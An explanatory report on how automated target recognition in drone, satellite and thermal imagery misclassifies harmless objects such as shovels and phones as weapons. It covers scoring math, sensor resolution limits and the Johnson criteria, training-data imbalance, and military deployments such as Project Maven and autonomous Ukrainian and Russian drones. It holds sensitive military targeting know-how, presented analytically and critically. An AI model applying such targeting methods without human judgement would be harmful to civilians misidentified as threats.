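# Misclassification by automated target recognition: how harmless objects and gestures are read as weapons

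## What is automated target recognition, and what is a misclassification?

Automated target recognition (ATR) is software that locates objects in military sensor data and assigns them to types, such as tank, truck or armed person. Armed forces run it on drone video, satellite pictures, thermal images and radar, sometimes to flag objects for an analyst and sometimes to guide a weapon. A misclassification happens when the software assigns an object to the wrong type. For example, it can fail to recognize a rifle or label a shovel as one.

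The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* defines ATR, in the narrow sense, as unaided processing that locates and classifies targets. It uses "aided target recognition" for systems in which a person takes part in the decision and the machine reduces that person's workload. According to the chapter, most ATR systems are aided in practice. Both kinds of system use the same recognition step, so both can produce the same wrong labels.

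### From the camera to the label

Suppose a drone films a man walking along the edge of a field with a shovel over his shoulder. The camera records the scene as a grid of pixels, in which the man is a small patch and the shovel is a thin line.

In the traditional design, a first stage searches the grid for anything that stands out from its surroundings and passes on a list of candidates. The software draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each candidate but has not yet identified what is inside. Many current neural networks find and label objects in a single pass, but the two tasks are still separate and can fail separately.

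Labelling falls to the recognition model, the trained part of the system. For each box it computes one raw number per class, a class being one of the fixed categories it can assign. A common design then converts the raw numbers into confidence scores between 0 and 1:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(n))]

Here z(k) is the raw number for class k, and n is the number of classes. Suppose the model has three classes, "rifle", "tool" and "empty hands", and produces raw numbers of 2.0, 1.3 and 0 for the man with the shovel. The scores are then about 0.61, 0.30 and 0.08.

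The scores must add up to one, and engineers fix the list of classes in advance. If they had left out "tool", the same picture and the same raw numbers for the other two classes would have given "rifle" a score of 0.88. *Definitions and Performance Measures* notes that a class list never covers everything and that designers can add a label of "other". It also warns that treating 0.61 as a probability often assumes that all classes were equally likely before the image arrived and that the training images represent the images the system now receives.

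The system then compares the score with a threshold, and shows the label or acts on it only if the score is higher. It labels the man "rifle" at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Some systems report only the highest score and its class, so the people who receive the output don't learn that "tool" came second.

As the man keeps walking, tracking software links his box in one frame to his box in the next. If later frames show the blade of the shovel, the software may correct the label. It may also keep the wrong early label, depending on how the engineers chose to combine scores over time.

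Finally, the system issues a target report, which gives at least a position in the image, a position on the map, the assigned classes and their probability estimates. The report goes to a screen or to a weapon's guidance system. A person who checks the label on a screen may see a poorer picture than the software processed. In the textbook's example, the ATR receives 120 frames a second at 14 bits per pixel, while the viewer gets 30 frames a second at 8 bits, with graphics drawn on top.

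Developers have long known about the shovel problem. The same chapter describes a programme called Dismount Identification Friend or Foe ("dismount" is a military term for a person on foot). It counted a person as identified once the system had determined that he was carrying a large weapon rather than a "confuser" object, such as lumber or a farm tool.

### From templates to neural networks

In the earliest approach, engineers wrote rules by hand. A rule might classify a bright region in a thermal image as a vehicle if it had a certain length and width and a hot spot where an engine would sit. Template matching replaced the rules with stored pictures. The software slides a picture of a tank, seen from one angle, across the image and computes how closely the pixels agree at each position. If they agree closely enough, it reports a tank. Engineers need many templates because a tank looks different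 from every side, and mud, netting or an open hatch can also spoil the match.

Cruise missiles have used a related method in war. Tomahawk missiles carried a scene-matching system, the Digital Scene Matching Area Correlator, from the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russian autonomous weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. The system matched camera images of the terrain, so it recognised places rather than types of object.

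A neural network learns from examples instead of comparing an image with a stored picture. Training adjusts millions of numbers inside the network until its outputs match the labels people have given to a large set of example images. The network can then cope with angles and lighting that no engineer anticipated, which is why neural networks replaced templates after deep networks began winning image-recognition contests in 2012. But nobody writes down what makes something a rifle. The network's criterion is spread across its internal numbers, so an engineer can't look at it directly, as they could with a template.

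### Where armed forces use it

The best-documented American use of ATR is in Project Maven, a programme the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes the programme from the software platform that shares its name. The programme's products include ATR models that find and label objects in imagery. The platform, Maven Smart System, combines those labels with many other feeds, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

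The platform shows a possible target in live drone or satellite video inside a yellow box. Analysts are responsible for validating the label. In the same interface, a user can then select the target, compare available nearby weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result.

Kraus (2026), reviewing Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that a Pentagon official paid a startup $120,000 for a demonstration model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. By the end of 2017 the Maven team was running algorithms on drone footage over Somalia. Special operators there at first disconnected them as useless, and even after the operators saw some benefit, more than half of the detections were wrong. The programme's stated aim was to sort through footage that nobody had time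 to watch. But Manson, in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, writes that its founder, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, and his backers intended from the start to use AI to target people and objects. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the platform for that purpose in 2020. Two years later it was passing "points of interest" to Ukraine, 267 of them on its busiest day.

By September 2026 the platform had more than 100,000 users and had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, according to Pentagon officials quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps has since opened it to all its commands, including the reserves. These figures do not show how many of the targets began as ATR detections, or how many of those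 detections were right, because a strike can rest on intercepted signals, documents or older intelligence as well as on a label in an image.

Accounts of the human check also differ. CSIS says the platform can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. Kraus cites an officer from Manson's book who described agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." One officer's recollection cannot establish general practice, but it is a reason to ask how long an analyst spends on each yellow box, for which there is no published figure.

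Drones in Ukraine use related software in the last seconds before impact. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, which relays a Business Insider report, describes a function called target lock. The pilot finds the target on the video feed and marks it. If Russian jamming then cuts the link, the software keeps following the marked object and steers the drone into it. The pilot classifies the target, and the software tracks that patch of the image. Its typical failure would be to slip onto something next to the target. Some of these guidance systems use AI, and others run a pre-programmed routine.

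Other designs leave more to the recognition model. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* reports that, by Ukraine's account, some drones that lost their signal during Operation Spider's Web in June 2025 flew on along a planned route, and their warheads activated automatically on detecting a target. Ukrainian intelligence also describes Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose objects to attack, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. If such a weapon misclassifies an object, no one is there to catch the mistake. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes the software as a computing system that compares camera images with examples uploaded beforehand and adjusts the engines or control surfaces accordingly. In his view, it does not understand a situation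 as an operator does.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of Congress, reviewed ten military and intelligence AI projects and found that automatic target recognition was the main priority, according to Report's *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026). Planned uses include uncrewed naval craft and the Army's future XM30 fighting vehicle, whose sensors are meant to detect and track enemy drones. Drawing on a GAO study, Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials concede Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines.

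### Counting right and wrong labels

Suppose an ATR system looks at 1,000 people, of whom 100 carry rifles and 900 carry tools or nothing, and labels each of them "rifle" or "no rifle". With made-up but plausible numbers, the outcome might look like this:

| | Label "rifle" | Label "no rifle" |
|---|---|---|
| Person has a rifle (100) | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Person has no rifle (900) | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives |

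A false positive is a harmless person or object that the system labels as a weapon, threat or target. A false negative is a real weapon, threat or target that the system misses. For example, if 100 people in a group of 1,000 carry rifles, a system might correctly label 90 of them and wrongly label 45 of the other 900. Recall is the share of real rifles that the system finds, which is 90 / (90 + 10), or 90%. Precision is the share of "rifle" labels that are correct, which is 90 / (90 + 45), or about 67%. The system labels 94.5% of all people correctly, but one in three of those it marks as armed has no rifle.

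Military engineers usually say "probability of detection" for recall and "false alarm" for a false positive. Recall means little on its own because, as *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out, a system that declares a target at every pixel will find 100% of the targets.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more rifles, and lowering it does the opposite. At a higher threshold, the same system might find only 70 of the 100 rifles but raise only 10 false alarms, which lifts precision to 87.5% and drops recall to 70%. The receiver operating characteristic curve, which dates from radar evaluation in the 1950s, plots the probability of detection against the probability of false alarm for every possible threshold. As long as some shovels score higher than some rifles, no threshold removes both kinds of error.

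A system with more classes needs a larger table, called a confusion matrix, with a row for each true class and a column for each reported one. The cell where the "shovel" row meets the "rifle" column counts the shovels that the system reported as rifles, which is the error that matters for the man in the field.

Such tables are less exact than they look. In video, a single rock can set off 30 false alarms a second, and testers must decide whether to count these as one error or thirty. People also assign the true classes by examining the images, often with help from instruments on the test site, so the textbook labels the "truth" side of its matrix "actually, expert opinion".

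### Four errors that share a name

"Misidentification" can refer to four different events. In one, the software reports an object where there is none. A hot patch of ground or a gap between two trees can resemble a target closely enough that the software draws a box around it and labels it.

In another kind of error, the system detects a real object but assigns it the wrong class. For example, it may draw an accurate bounding box around a shovel but label it "rifle".

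An error of inference is a wrong conclusion drawn from a correct label. For example, a man is correctly labelled as having a rifle, and someone concludes that he is a fighter, though he may be guarding his sheep. Similarly, both NATO members and their adversaries have operated the T-72 tank, so the correct label "T-72" doesn't establish whose tank it is. Some class names already include an inference. *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists "a person planting an IED" (an improvised explosive device) among the events that an ATR might detect, but a farmer digging a drain makes much the same movements. Labelling a raised arm a "threatening gesture" also adds a judgement about what the person intends.

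Outdated information causes a different kind of failure. Analysts may recognise a building correctly and still strike it because a database lists it as a barracks years after a clinic moved in. Better image recognition would not prevent this. Investigators cannot tell from a strike's death toll which error caused the strike, so they have to trace how the building became a target. This applies to cases such as the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 civilians, according to research cited in Minval Politika's *Нейросети научились выбирать цели для убийства*.

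The confusion table records only some of these errors. A phantom object and a shovel labeled "rifle" both count as false positives. The shepherd's rifle counts as a true positive because the label was correct, and a strike on an old database entry does not appear in the table at all. A weapon detector could therefore reach perfect precision and still contribute to the death of a harmless man who owns a gun. The rest of this report mainly covers wrong classes and wrong inferences of hostility, since both start from what an image shows of a person and what he is holding.

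## How much of a shovel or a hand does the sensor capture?

The sensor is the first limit on what an image shows of a person's hands. If a shovel and a rifle produce the same pixels, the recognition model gives them the same scores. Some other cue then determines the label, such as the surroundings or what the model learned in training about which objects are common. Real images are never exactly identical, but the effect is nearly the same when they differ by less than the sensor's random noise.

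Human analysts run into this limit too. Heather Linebaugh was a US Air Force imagery analyst from 2009 to 2012, according to Common Dreams' *Heather Linebaugh*. In a Guardian article excerpted in Hot Air's *I worked on the US drone program* (2013), she wrote that even on a clear day, the best analysts found it hard to be sure that someone on drone video had a weapon. She recalled the question "what if it's a shovel, and not a weapon?" This is one person's account of sensors that are now more than a decade old, but engineers had been quantifying the problem long before she served.

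### The Johnson criteria

In 1958 John Johnson, who worked on night-vision equipment for the US Army, measured how sharp the image of a military target had to be for observers to tell what it was. He expressed sharpness in cycles, or line pairs. A cycle is one dark bar beside one light bar, and the number of cycles on a target is the number of pairs an observer can just make out across it. A digital camera needs at least two pixels per cycle, one for each bar.

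*History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) lists Johnson's results beside the revised values from ACQUIRE, a 1990 target-acquisition model. Each value is the number of cycles at which a group of observers succeeds half the time.

| Task | What the observer can tell | Johnson, 1958 | ACQUIRE, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something of military interest is there | 1.0 ± 0.25 | 0.75 |
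| Recognition | It is a tank rather than a jeep | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Identification | It is a particular model of tank | 6.4 ± 1.5 | 6.0 |

Johnson's values are cycles across the target's smallest dimension, while the later ones are cycles across the geometric mean of its height and width, as Leachtenauer explains in a comparison of the two. In both columns, "recognition" and "identification" are levels of difficulty for a person looking at a picture.

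For images sharper or blurrier than these halfway points, engineers use the target transfer probability function:

P = (N/N50)^E / (1 + (N/N50)^E), with E = 2.7 + 0.7(N/N50)

N is the number of cycles the sensor resolves on the target, N50 is the number needed for 50% success at the task, and P is the probability of success when the observer has unlimited time. At half of N50, the exponent E is 3.05 and (N/N50)^E is about 0.12, so P is 0.12/1.12, or about 0.11. At N50, P is 0.50. At twice N50, E is 4.1 and (N/N50)^E is about 17, so P is about 0.94.

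The number of cycles on a target halves when its distance doubles. If haze and blur stay the same, observers who identify a target half the time at 500 m will almost always identify it at 250 m and rarely at 1,000 m. Leachtenauer puts the number of cycles needed for 90% success at 1.75 times N50, which agrees with the formula.

Engineers fitted the curve's exponent to tests on human observers, and the curve predicts a group's average performance rather than any one person's. In a 1969 symbol-reading experiment described in a history by Sjaardema and colleagues, individual scores ranged from 50% to 97%. A 1983 study in the same history found that the cycles needed for detection rose from 0.5 in a plain scene to 2.5 in a cluttered one.

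A neural network could do better or worse than the curve, because it can use finer gradations of brightness than a screen displays but can also fail on blur that a person would tolerate. Engineers would have to measure a separate curve for each network and each kind of blur. SPIE, the optics society, lists work of this sort, in which researchers train the network YOLO ("You Only Look Once") on still images, then test it on video with different amounts of vibration blur.

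### A shovel at 500 metres

The number of image pixels an object covers, called pixels on target, follows from simple geometry. In its guide *Alternate Methods*, the camera maker Infiniti Optics calculates this number from the sensor and the lens, and acknowledges that the method leaves out weather.

In a thermal camera with 12-micrometre pixels and a 50 mm lens, each pixel covers a width equal to 0.00024 times the distance to the scene (0.012 mm divided by 50 mm). At 500 m, that is 12 cm. The sizes below are typical.

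| Object | Real size | Pixels at 500 m |
|---|---|---|
| Rifle, length | 0.9 m | 7.5 |
| Shovel, length | 1.2 m | 10 |
| Shovel shaft, width | 4 cm | 0.3 |
| Shovel blade, length | 25 cm | 2 |
| Hand, width | 9 cm | 0.75 |

The shovel's shaft is narrower than a pixel, and each pixel records roughly the average of everything inside it. If the shaft is 3°C warmer than the grass behind it and fills a third of the pixel, the pixel reads about 1°C warmer than its neighbours. A thicker shaft with a smaller temperature difference would give the same reading. The image can therefore show that something long and thin is there, but not whether it is a wooden pole or a steel barrel.

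The remaining cues are the blade and the overall length. The blade covers about two pixels, and a rifle's magazine and receiver (the body that houses the firing mechanism) can make a patch of similar size. Length would help distinguish the shovel from a rifle if the man held it square to the camera. But if he tilts the 1.2 m shovel about 41 degrees towards or away from the camera, it appears only 0.9 m long (1.2 × cos 41° ≈ 0.9) and spans the same 7.5 pixels as the rifle. A single frame gives no direct measure of that tilt.

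The sensor captures less detail of the hand than of the shovel. The hand is less than a pixel wide, so the image can't show whether the fingers are closed around a phone, a grenade or nothing, although the arm may still appear as a streak about five pixels long.

These counts are also the best case, because a real image would usually hold less detail than this camera's limit of twelve centimetres per pixel at that distance. According to Sjaardema and colleagues, imperfect lenses spread light into neighbouring pixels, and fog and smoke reduce detection further.

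### Tests with things people carry

The Johnson criteria grew out of work on vehicles, and in 2005 the US Army's night-vision laboratory adapted the terms to people. *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets* (Self, Miller and Dixon, 2005) sets out the scheme. An observer who achieves "recognition" of a person may see only that he is carrying a "linear two-hand held object". Telling whether it is a "rifle or rake or shovel" requires "identification", which is harder. At a further level, feature identification, the observer can tell an M16 from an AK-47. The observer does not learn at any level which side the person is on. Self and colleagues add that deciding whether someone is a combatant doesn't fit a series of levels like this, because it depends on weighing several observations together with knowledge of the situation.

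New tasks required new values of N50, the number of cycles needed for 50% identification. Moyer, Hixson and colleagues (2006), in *Probability of identification of small hand-held objects for electro-optic forward-looking infrared systems*, photographed 12 objects that people hold in one hand, ranging from innocuous to potentially lethal. They photographed each from 12 angles, in visible light and in two infrared bands. In one experiment they measured N50 by blurring the pictures step by step and asking observers to name the objects. In another they also reduced the number of pixels to imitate greater distances. They then compared the observers' scores with the ranges that the Army's models predicted from the new values, and treated the comparison as verification. Krapels, Driggers and colleagues (2005), in *Handheld threat object identification performance*, also used 12 hand-held objects,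 mixing possible weapons with objects likely to be mistaken for them. The set included a hand grenade and a mobile phone.

For *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects* (2012), Adomeit used a dual-band infrared camera to record a person holding 13 different objects in front of the chest, at four distances. Seventeen observers then identified the object in each picture from the list of 13, with no time limit. From their answers he derived a standard target 0.24 m in size and 1°C different from its background. Observers need 2.5 line pairs across this target to tell that the person is carrying something, 3.5 to tell a weapon from civilian equipment, and 5 to name the object, for example as an AK-47, an axe or a shovel. Adomeit calls these values preliminary because he had yet to test other viewing angles, other ways of carrying the objects, and movement.

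For the camera above, 0.24 m spans two pixels at 500 m, or one line pair at most. With his values, the target transfer probability function gives about a 3% chance of telling a weapon from a tool and a 1% chance of naming the object, so an observer who had to answer would in effect be guessing. At 200 m the camera resolves 2.5 line pairs. Observers would then have a 50% chance of noticing that the man is carrying something, about a 25% chance of telling a weapon from a tool, and about an 11% chance of naming the object. So at some distances people can often see that he is holding something but usually can't tell what it is. To have a 50% chance of naming it, they would need to be within about 100 m.

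A vehicle at 500 m is much easier to identify. A NATO standard for image intensifiers, in a copy hosted by the Nippon Foundation, uses a target 2.3 m square and requires six line pairs for identification. The example camera would put about 9.6 line pairs on such a target, and the formula gives an 86% chance of identifying it. A sensor that performs well on tanks can be nearly useless for identifying what a person on foot is holding.

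### The shovel in drone photographs

The most direct public test of shovels against firearms used civilian drones. In *UAS for Public Safety*, Cerreta, Denney and colleagues (2022) tested whether police could use a drone to pick out an attacker in a crowd. They photographed groups of four people in Arizona from 25, 50, 75 and 100 feet (about 8 to 30 m), with the camera pointing down at 45 degrees. One person held a knife, pistol, rifle, shotgun or shovel, or nobody held anything. They took colour and near-infrared pictures of all six conditions at each distance, 48 in total. The 102 participants, recruited through public-safety aviation and drone groups, clicked on the weapon in each picture and then named it from a list.

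The rate of correct detection in colour images fell from 0.91 at 25 feet to 0.79, 0.55 and then 0.44 at 100 feet. The rate in near infrared fell from 0.97 to 0.55. The pistol had the lowest rate in colour, 0.40, because it was black against a black sweatshirt. Near infrared raised its rate to 0.73 because the sweatshirt reflected that light and appeared white while the pistol stayed dark.

In colour images, the shovel scored 0.87, the highest of any object, but it dropped to 0.71 in near infrared even though the rifle and shotgun both improved. Cerreta and colleagues point to the viewing angle, because the drone was not square to the person holding the shovel in the near-infrared pictures. The study design can't separate the effects of angle and camera, but foreshortening would lower the score.

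The study calculated the 0.87 for the shovel by dividing correct answers by correct answers plus "false negatives". Its written rules class a wrong weapon name as a "false positive", so someone who clicked on the shovel and called it a rifle would be left out of the calculation. The 0.87 therefore can't be read as the share of people who recognised the shovel. If 60 out of 100 people named the shovel, 9 missed it and 31 called it a rifle, the rate would be 60/69, or 0.87. The study's scoring table also contradicts the written rules, because it counts a click away from the weapon as a false negative and the text counts it as a false positive. The study doesn't report what people mistook the shovel for, which matters most here.

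The participants also had advantages that a drone crew lacks. They had seen sample pictures of the weapons, they could change their clicks before submitting, and five in six pictures contained one of the listed objects. Because the participants were all people, their scores don't directly measure how a recognition model would perform. Still, the scores fell substantially with distance for both cameras, and the drop began within 30 metres.

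### What more pixels, more frames or another sensor can restore

The surest remedy is to put more pixels on the object, by flying closer or using a longer lens. With a 250 mm lens instead of the 50 mm one, each pixel in the example covers 2.4 cm at 500 m, which puts the five line pairs across Adomeit's 0.24 m target. But a sensor 640 pixels wide would then cover a strip 15 m across instead of 77 m, so the operator or the software must already have a location to point it at.

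Processing a single image afterwards helps much less. Enlarging it adds pixels but no new measurements, and neural-network sharpening fills the gaps with detail typical of the network's training images. Raising the contrast doesn't restore missing features either. Sjaardema and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which contrast enhancement did not significantly improve recognition, probably because the images had never resolved the critical features.

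Several frames can hold more information than one. As the camera moves slightly, the pixel grid samples the shovel at different points, and software can combine the frames into a sharper image. The man may also turn and show the blade. In *New Target Acquisition Task for Contemporary Operating Environments*, Boettcher, Leonard and colleagues measured how much video helps. They filmed actors as nine types of people, including insurgents with AK-47s or rocket launchers, labourers with shovels or stacks of pipes, and reporters with microphone booms or shoulder cameras. The observers, mostly serving military personnel, first had to score at least 95% on unblurred video. They then named the type of person in blurred stills, or in blurred ten-second clips of the actor walking in a square, which showed every side.

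Boettcher and colleagues expressed the difficulty as V50, a newer counterpart of N50 that accounts for contrast as well as resolution. In daytime thermal images, V50 was 63 for stills and 16 for video. On a simple reading of their model, observers could do the same task at about four times the distance with video. At night the thermal values were 56 and 24, a smaller gain. Clothing may explain part of these results, since some of the labourers wore hard hats and the insurgents did not. The experiment therefore measured how well people judge a whole figure, rather than a shovel alone. The gain also depends on what the person does, and a longer video adds little if someone stands still with the blade hidden.

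A second sensor helps when it captures a difference that the first misses, as near infrared did for the black pistol. Merging two images into one is less reliable. Bergström, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing handheld object ID performance of digital night vision VNIR/LWIR fusion*, filmed two-handed objects from the side at night with a low-light camera and a thermal camera that shared a line of sight. Observers chose among eight objects. They did better with most of the merged images than with the low-light camera alone, but worse with most of them than with the thermal camera alone. Bergström and colleagues attribute this to poor contrast in the low-light images and caution against general conclusions from a single scene.

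## How does training data make a shovel look like a rifle?

When an image shows only that a man is holding something long and thin, the recognition model's label depends on its training images. If most of the long, thin objects in those images were rifles, the model will tend to label a shovel as a rifle too, because that label was usually right in training. This happens even when every training image is labeled correctly.

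### One training step

Supervised training uses examples that people have labelled. Engineers collect images, often frames of video, and annotators draw a box around each object of interest and pick its class from a list. The engineers then set some images aside for testing. *Confidence Aware SSD Ensemble with Weighted Boxes Fusion for Weapon Detection* (2025), for example, divides 15,251 pictures of weapons into about 80% for training, 10% for checking progress and 10% for the final test.

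For each training image the network computes its raw numbers and converts them into confidence scores. A formula called the cross-entropy loss then measures how badly the scores fit the annotator's label:

L = −ln p(labelled class)

The loss is zero if the model gives the labelled class a score of 1, and it grows without limit as that score approaches 0. The model gave the man with the shovel scores of 0.61 for "rifle", 0.30 for "tool" and 0.08 for "empty hands". If the annotator labelled him "tool", the loss is −ln 0.30, or about 1.2.

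Training then changes the network to reduce the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to each raw number is the score minus 1 for the labelled class, and the score itself for every other class. Here the slopes are 0.61 for "rifle", −0.70 for "tool" and 0.08 for "empty hands". Moving each raw number against its slope, with a step size of 0.5, takes "rifle" from 2.0 down to 1.69 and "tool" from 1.3 up to 1.65. The new scores are 0.47, 0.45 and 0.08, and the loss falls to about 0.8.

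A procedure called backpropagation calculates how much each of the network's internal numbers, or weights, contributed to the loss, and training then adjusts them all slightly. These weights do not correspond one-to-one with the raw numbers in the input. Training repeats this process over the whole collection many times. Networks that also draw boxes around objects have a second loss for the position of the box.

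The calculation uses only the scores and the annotators' labels, with no definition of a rifle. A feature such as a shovel's blade therefore affects the result only if using it lowers the loss on the training images.

### What the class list leaves out

The pictures in *Confidence Aware SSD Ensemble* fall into three classes: guns, knives and heavy weapons such as rifles and shotguns. There is no class for harmless objects. A detector trained on these classes can either label a shovel as one of these weapons or treat it as background and report nothing.

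A detector should classify a shovel as background, and detectors learn what counts as background from examples. During training, every part of an image outside the annotators' boxes is background. If an image contains a shovel that nobody has drawn a box around, the loss rises whenever the model labels the shovel a weapon. Images of shovels can therefore improve the model even if shovels have no class of their own.

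If the training images include no shovels, training never corrects how the model scores them. The model scores a new shovel by its visible features, and it has learned from thousands of images to give a long, straight shape held between two hands a high score for "heavy weapon".

Many detectors compute each class score separately, as p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), so the scores need not add up to one and can all be low. A shovel can still score high as a rifle, though, because its scores will be low only if training has lowered them for shovels or for something that looks like one.

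Merging classes also removes distinctions. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a detector with a single class, "weapon", for firearms, blades and blunt objects, including baseball bats. The paper's rationale is that guards need to know that a weapon is present, but not its exact type. That is sensible for an alarm, but training then doesn't penalize the model for confusing a bat with a rifle, or reward it for telling a wooden shaft from a steel barrel, a distinction that would help it avoid mistaking a shovel for a rifle.

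*Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026) adds smartphone footage of iron, wooden and plastic rods because existing weapon datasets contain few Indian public scenes and concentrate on firearms and knives. It groups the rods as "blunt object", a class alongside "gun" and "knife". A shovel's handle is a wooden rod. If this detector raised an alarm over a labourer's shovel, it would be applying its class list correctly, and the error would come from treating every rod as a threat.

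### 950 rifles and 20 shovels

Suppose a training set contains 950 pictures of rifles and 20 of shovels. In each, the object appears as a long thin thing held in both hands, and suppose for now that the model uses only that cue. All 970 pictures then look the same to it, so it must give them all the same score p for "rifle". The average loss is

L = −[950 ln p + 20 ln(1 − p)] / 970

The training loss is smallest when p, the predicted probability of a rifle, is 950/970, or about 0.98. Training stops there because the rifles and shovels pull the score equally in opposite directions. Each of the 950 rifles pushes it up by about 0.02 and each of the 20 shovels pushes it down by about 0.98, so each group's total is about 19.6.

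A man who walks past with a shovel gets a score of 0.98 for "rifle" because 98% of similar shapes in the training set were rifles. The score correctly summarizes the training set but contains no information about the object in his hands.

Using the blade would improve the model only slightly, because its average loss with the single cue is already 0.10 and it labels 98% of the training pictures correctly by calling everything a rifle. Adding 930 more shovels, for 950 of each object, lowers the best score from the old cue to 0.5 and raises the average loss to 0.69. Using the blade to separate the two classes could then remove nearly all of that loss, about seven times as much as before.

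The added shovel images are hard negatives, meaning training images of harmless things that closely resemble a target. A thousand pictures of cows would barely change the model's weights, because the model already gives cows a low score for "rifle", which makes their loss close to zero.

Engineers who lack the extra pictures sometimes count each of the 20 shovels 47.5 times in the loss instead. This also brings the score from the shared cue down to 0.5. But a large network can then reduce its loss by memorising the 20 pictures, perhaps by the wall or field behind each shovel, and still fail on the twenty-first. Real networks can also use many more cues than this example allows, and might learn to recognise the blade from 20 good pictures. The calculation shows how strongly training pushes a network to use the blade, but it can't predict what a particular network will learn.

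Hard negatives also can't add a feature that the image lacks. Suppose the blade is visible in only half of the 950 shovel pictures. The pictures without a visible blade are 950 rifles and 475 shovels, so the best "rifle" score for these pictures is 950/1,425, or 0.67. A man whose body hides the blade of his shovel gets that score, which is enough to pass a threshold of 0.5. At 500 metres, where the blade covers about two pixels of the example camera, most shovels would fall into the group without a visible blade.

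Adding more shovels to the training data also makes the system more likely to miss weapons. A rifle seen only as a long thin shape scored 0.98 before the change and 0.67 after it, so a system with a threshold of 0.7 would now miss it.

### Phones, purses and pistols

A research group at the University of Granada trained its first pistol detector mainly on pictures from the internet, using two classes, pistol and background. The detector worked well on pistols but also mistook banknotes, purses, smartphones and bank cards for pistols when people held them in a similar way. Pérez-Hernández, Tabik and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Object Detection Binary Classifiers methodology based on deep learning* that the model was treating the way people hold pistols as a key feature of a pistol.

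The researchers built a new collection, Sohas_weapon, with six classes: pistol, knife, smartphone, banknote, purse and card. They assembled it in four stages and trained the same classifier on each, starting from a network already trained on a large set of general photographs. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in one number, averaged over the six classes on one test set.

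| Training set | Weapon images | Harmless images | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, mostly from the internet | 3,394 | 1,316 | 79.9% |
| Second, with photographs from a reflex camera | 3,523 | 1,931 | 84.2% |
| Third, with frames from surveillance cameras | 3,681 | 2,977 | 89.6% |
| Final, without blurred or unrecognisable images | 3,459 | 2,221 | 91.1% |

Between the first and third stages, the number of harmless images more than doubled, the number of weapon images grew by only 8%, and F1 rose by almost ten points. The theory of hard negatives predicts this gain, but the new images also came from different cameras, and training on surveillance images would help with surveillance footage anyway. In the final stage, F1 rose again although the number of harmless images fell, so image quality mattered too.

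Even with the best method on the final collection, the classifier labelled 14 of the 406 harmless test objects (3.4%) as a pistol or a knife. Six were purses, five were phones and three were cards. It labelled 6 of 764 weapons as harmless objects. Each test picture was cropped to a single object, which makes the task easier than searching a whole video frame.

That method replaces the single six-class classifier with 15 small ones, one for each pair of classes. The classifier for pistols and phones is trained only on those two classes, so it can lower its loss only by learning what separates a pistol from a phone. The system then combines the 15 results.

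For video, Pérez-Hernández and colleagues used an ordinary detector to propose boxes and the pairwise classifiers to relabel them. In footage of a small office, with a threshold of 10%, the detector alone produced 630 false positives among 1,819 boxes. The best two-stage version produced 274, or 56.5% fewer. The improvement shrank as the threshold rose, and in one video at a threshold of 90%, one version of the method increased false positives from 133 to 155. The counts include every wrong label, so mistaking a purse for a card counts as much as mistaking it for a pistol. The detector used for comparison had also trained on the look-alikes, so the difference in counts measures the effect of the second stage of classification.

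*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework* reuses the Granada pictures as hard negatives in the strict sense. It deletes the labels of 2,071 phones, banknotes, wallets and cards but keeps the images, each with an empty label file. If the model detects a weapon in one of these images during training, the loss increases.

To measure the benefit of training on look-alikes properly, engineers would have to train the same detector with and without them and count how often each version labels the same harmless objects as weapons. The Granada figures only approximate this comparison. The choice of look-alikes also matters, because a detector that has learned to tell phones and wallets from pistols may still mistake a shovel for a rifle.

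### Wrong labels and guessed labels

The examples so far assume correct labels, but annotators make mistakes, and the cross-entropy loss treats a wrong label the same as a correct one. If annotators accidentally label a random 190 of the 950 shovels "rifle", even a model that detects every blade will minimise its loss by giving shovels a score of 0.2 for "rifle", the share of them with that label. Random errors like these bring the scores closer together, but "shovel" still scores highest.

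Labeling errors that follow a pattern do more harm than random ones. An annotator who can't make out an object may guess from the rest of the scene. If 300 of the shovel pictures come from footage of a firefight, and annotators label 240 of those "rifle", the model fits the labels best by giving a shovel in similar footage a rifle score of 0.8, and so it learns the annotators' assumption. If the same people label the test images, the test will count that assumption as correct.

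A correct label can also mislead a model when the frame doesn't show the evidence for it. Annotators working on video can step forward to a frame in which a man turns and shows the blade of his shovel, then copy the label "shovel" back to earlier frames in which the blade is hidden. Because nothing about the object in those earlier frames supports the label, the model can learn to match it only from something else in the picture, such as the man's clothes or the field he is standing in.

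Pérez-Hernández and colleagues removed images in which a person could not recognise the object. This gives cleaner labels, but it also removes the kind of picture that a distant camera mostly produces. An alternative is to keep these images and add an "unknown" class for them.

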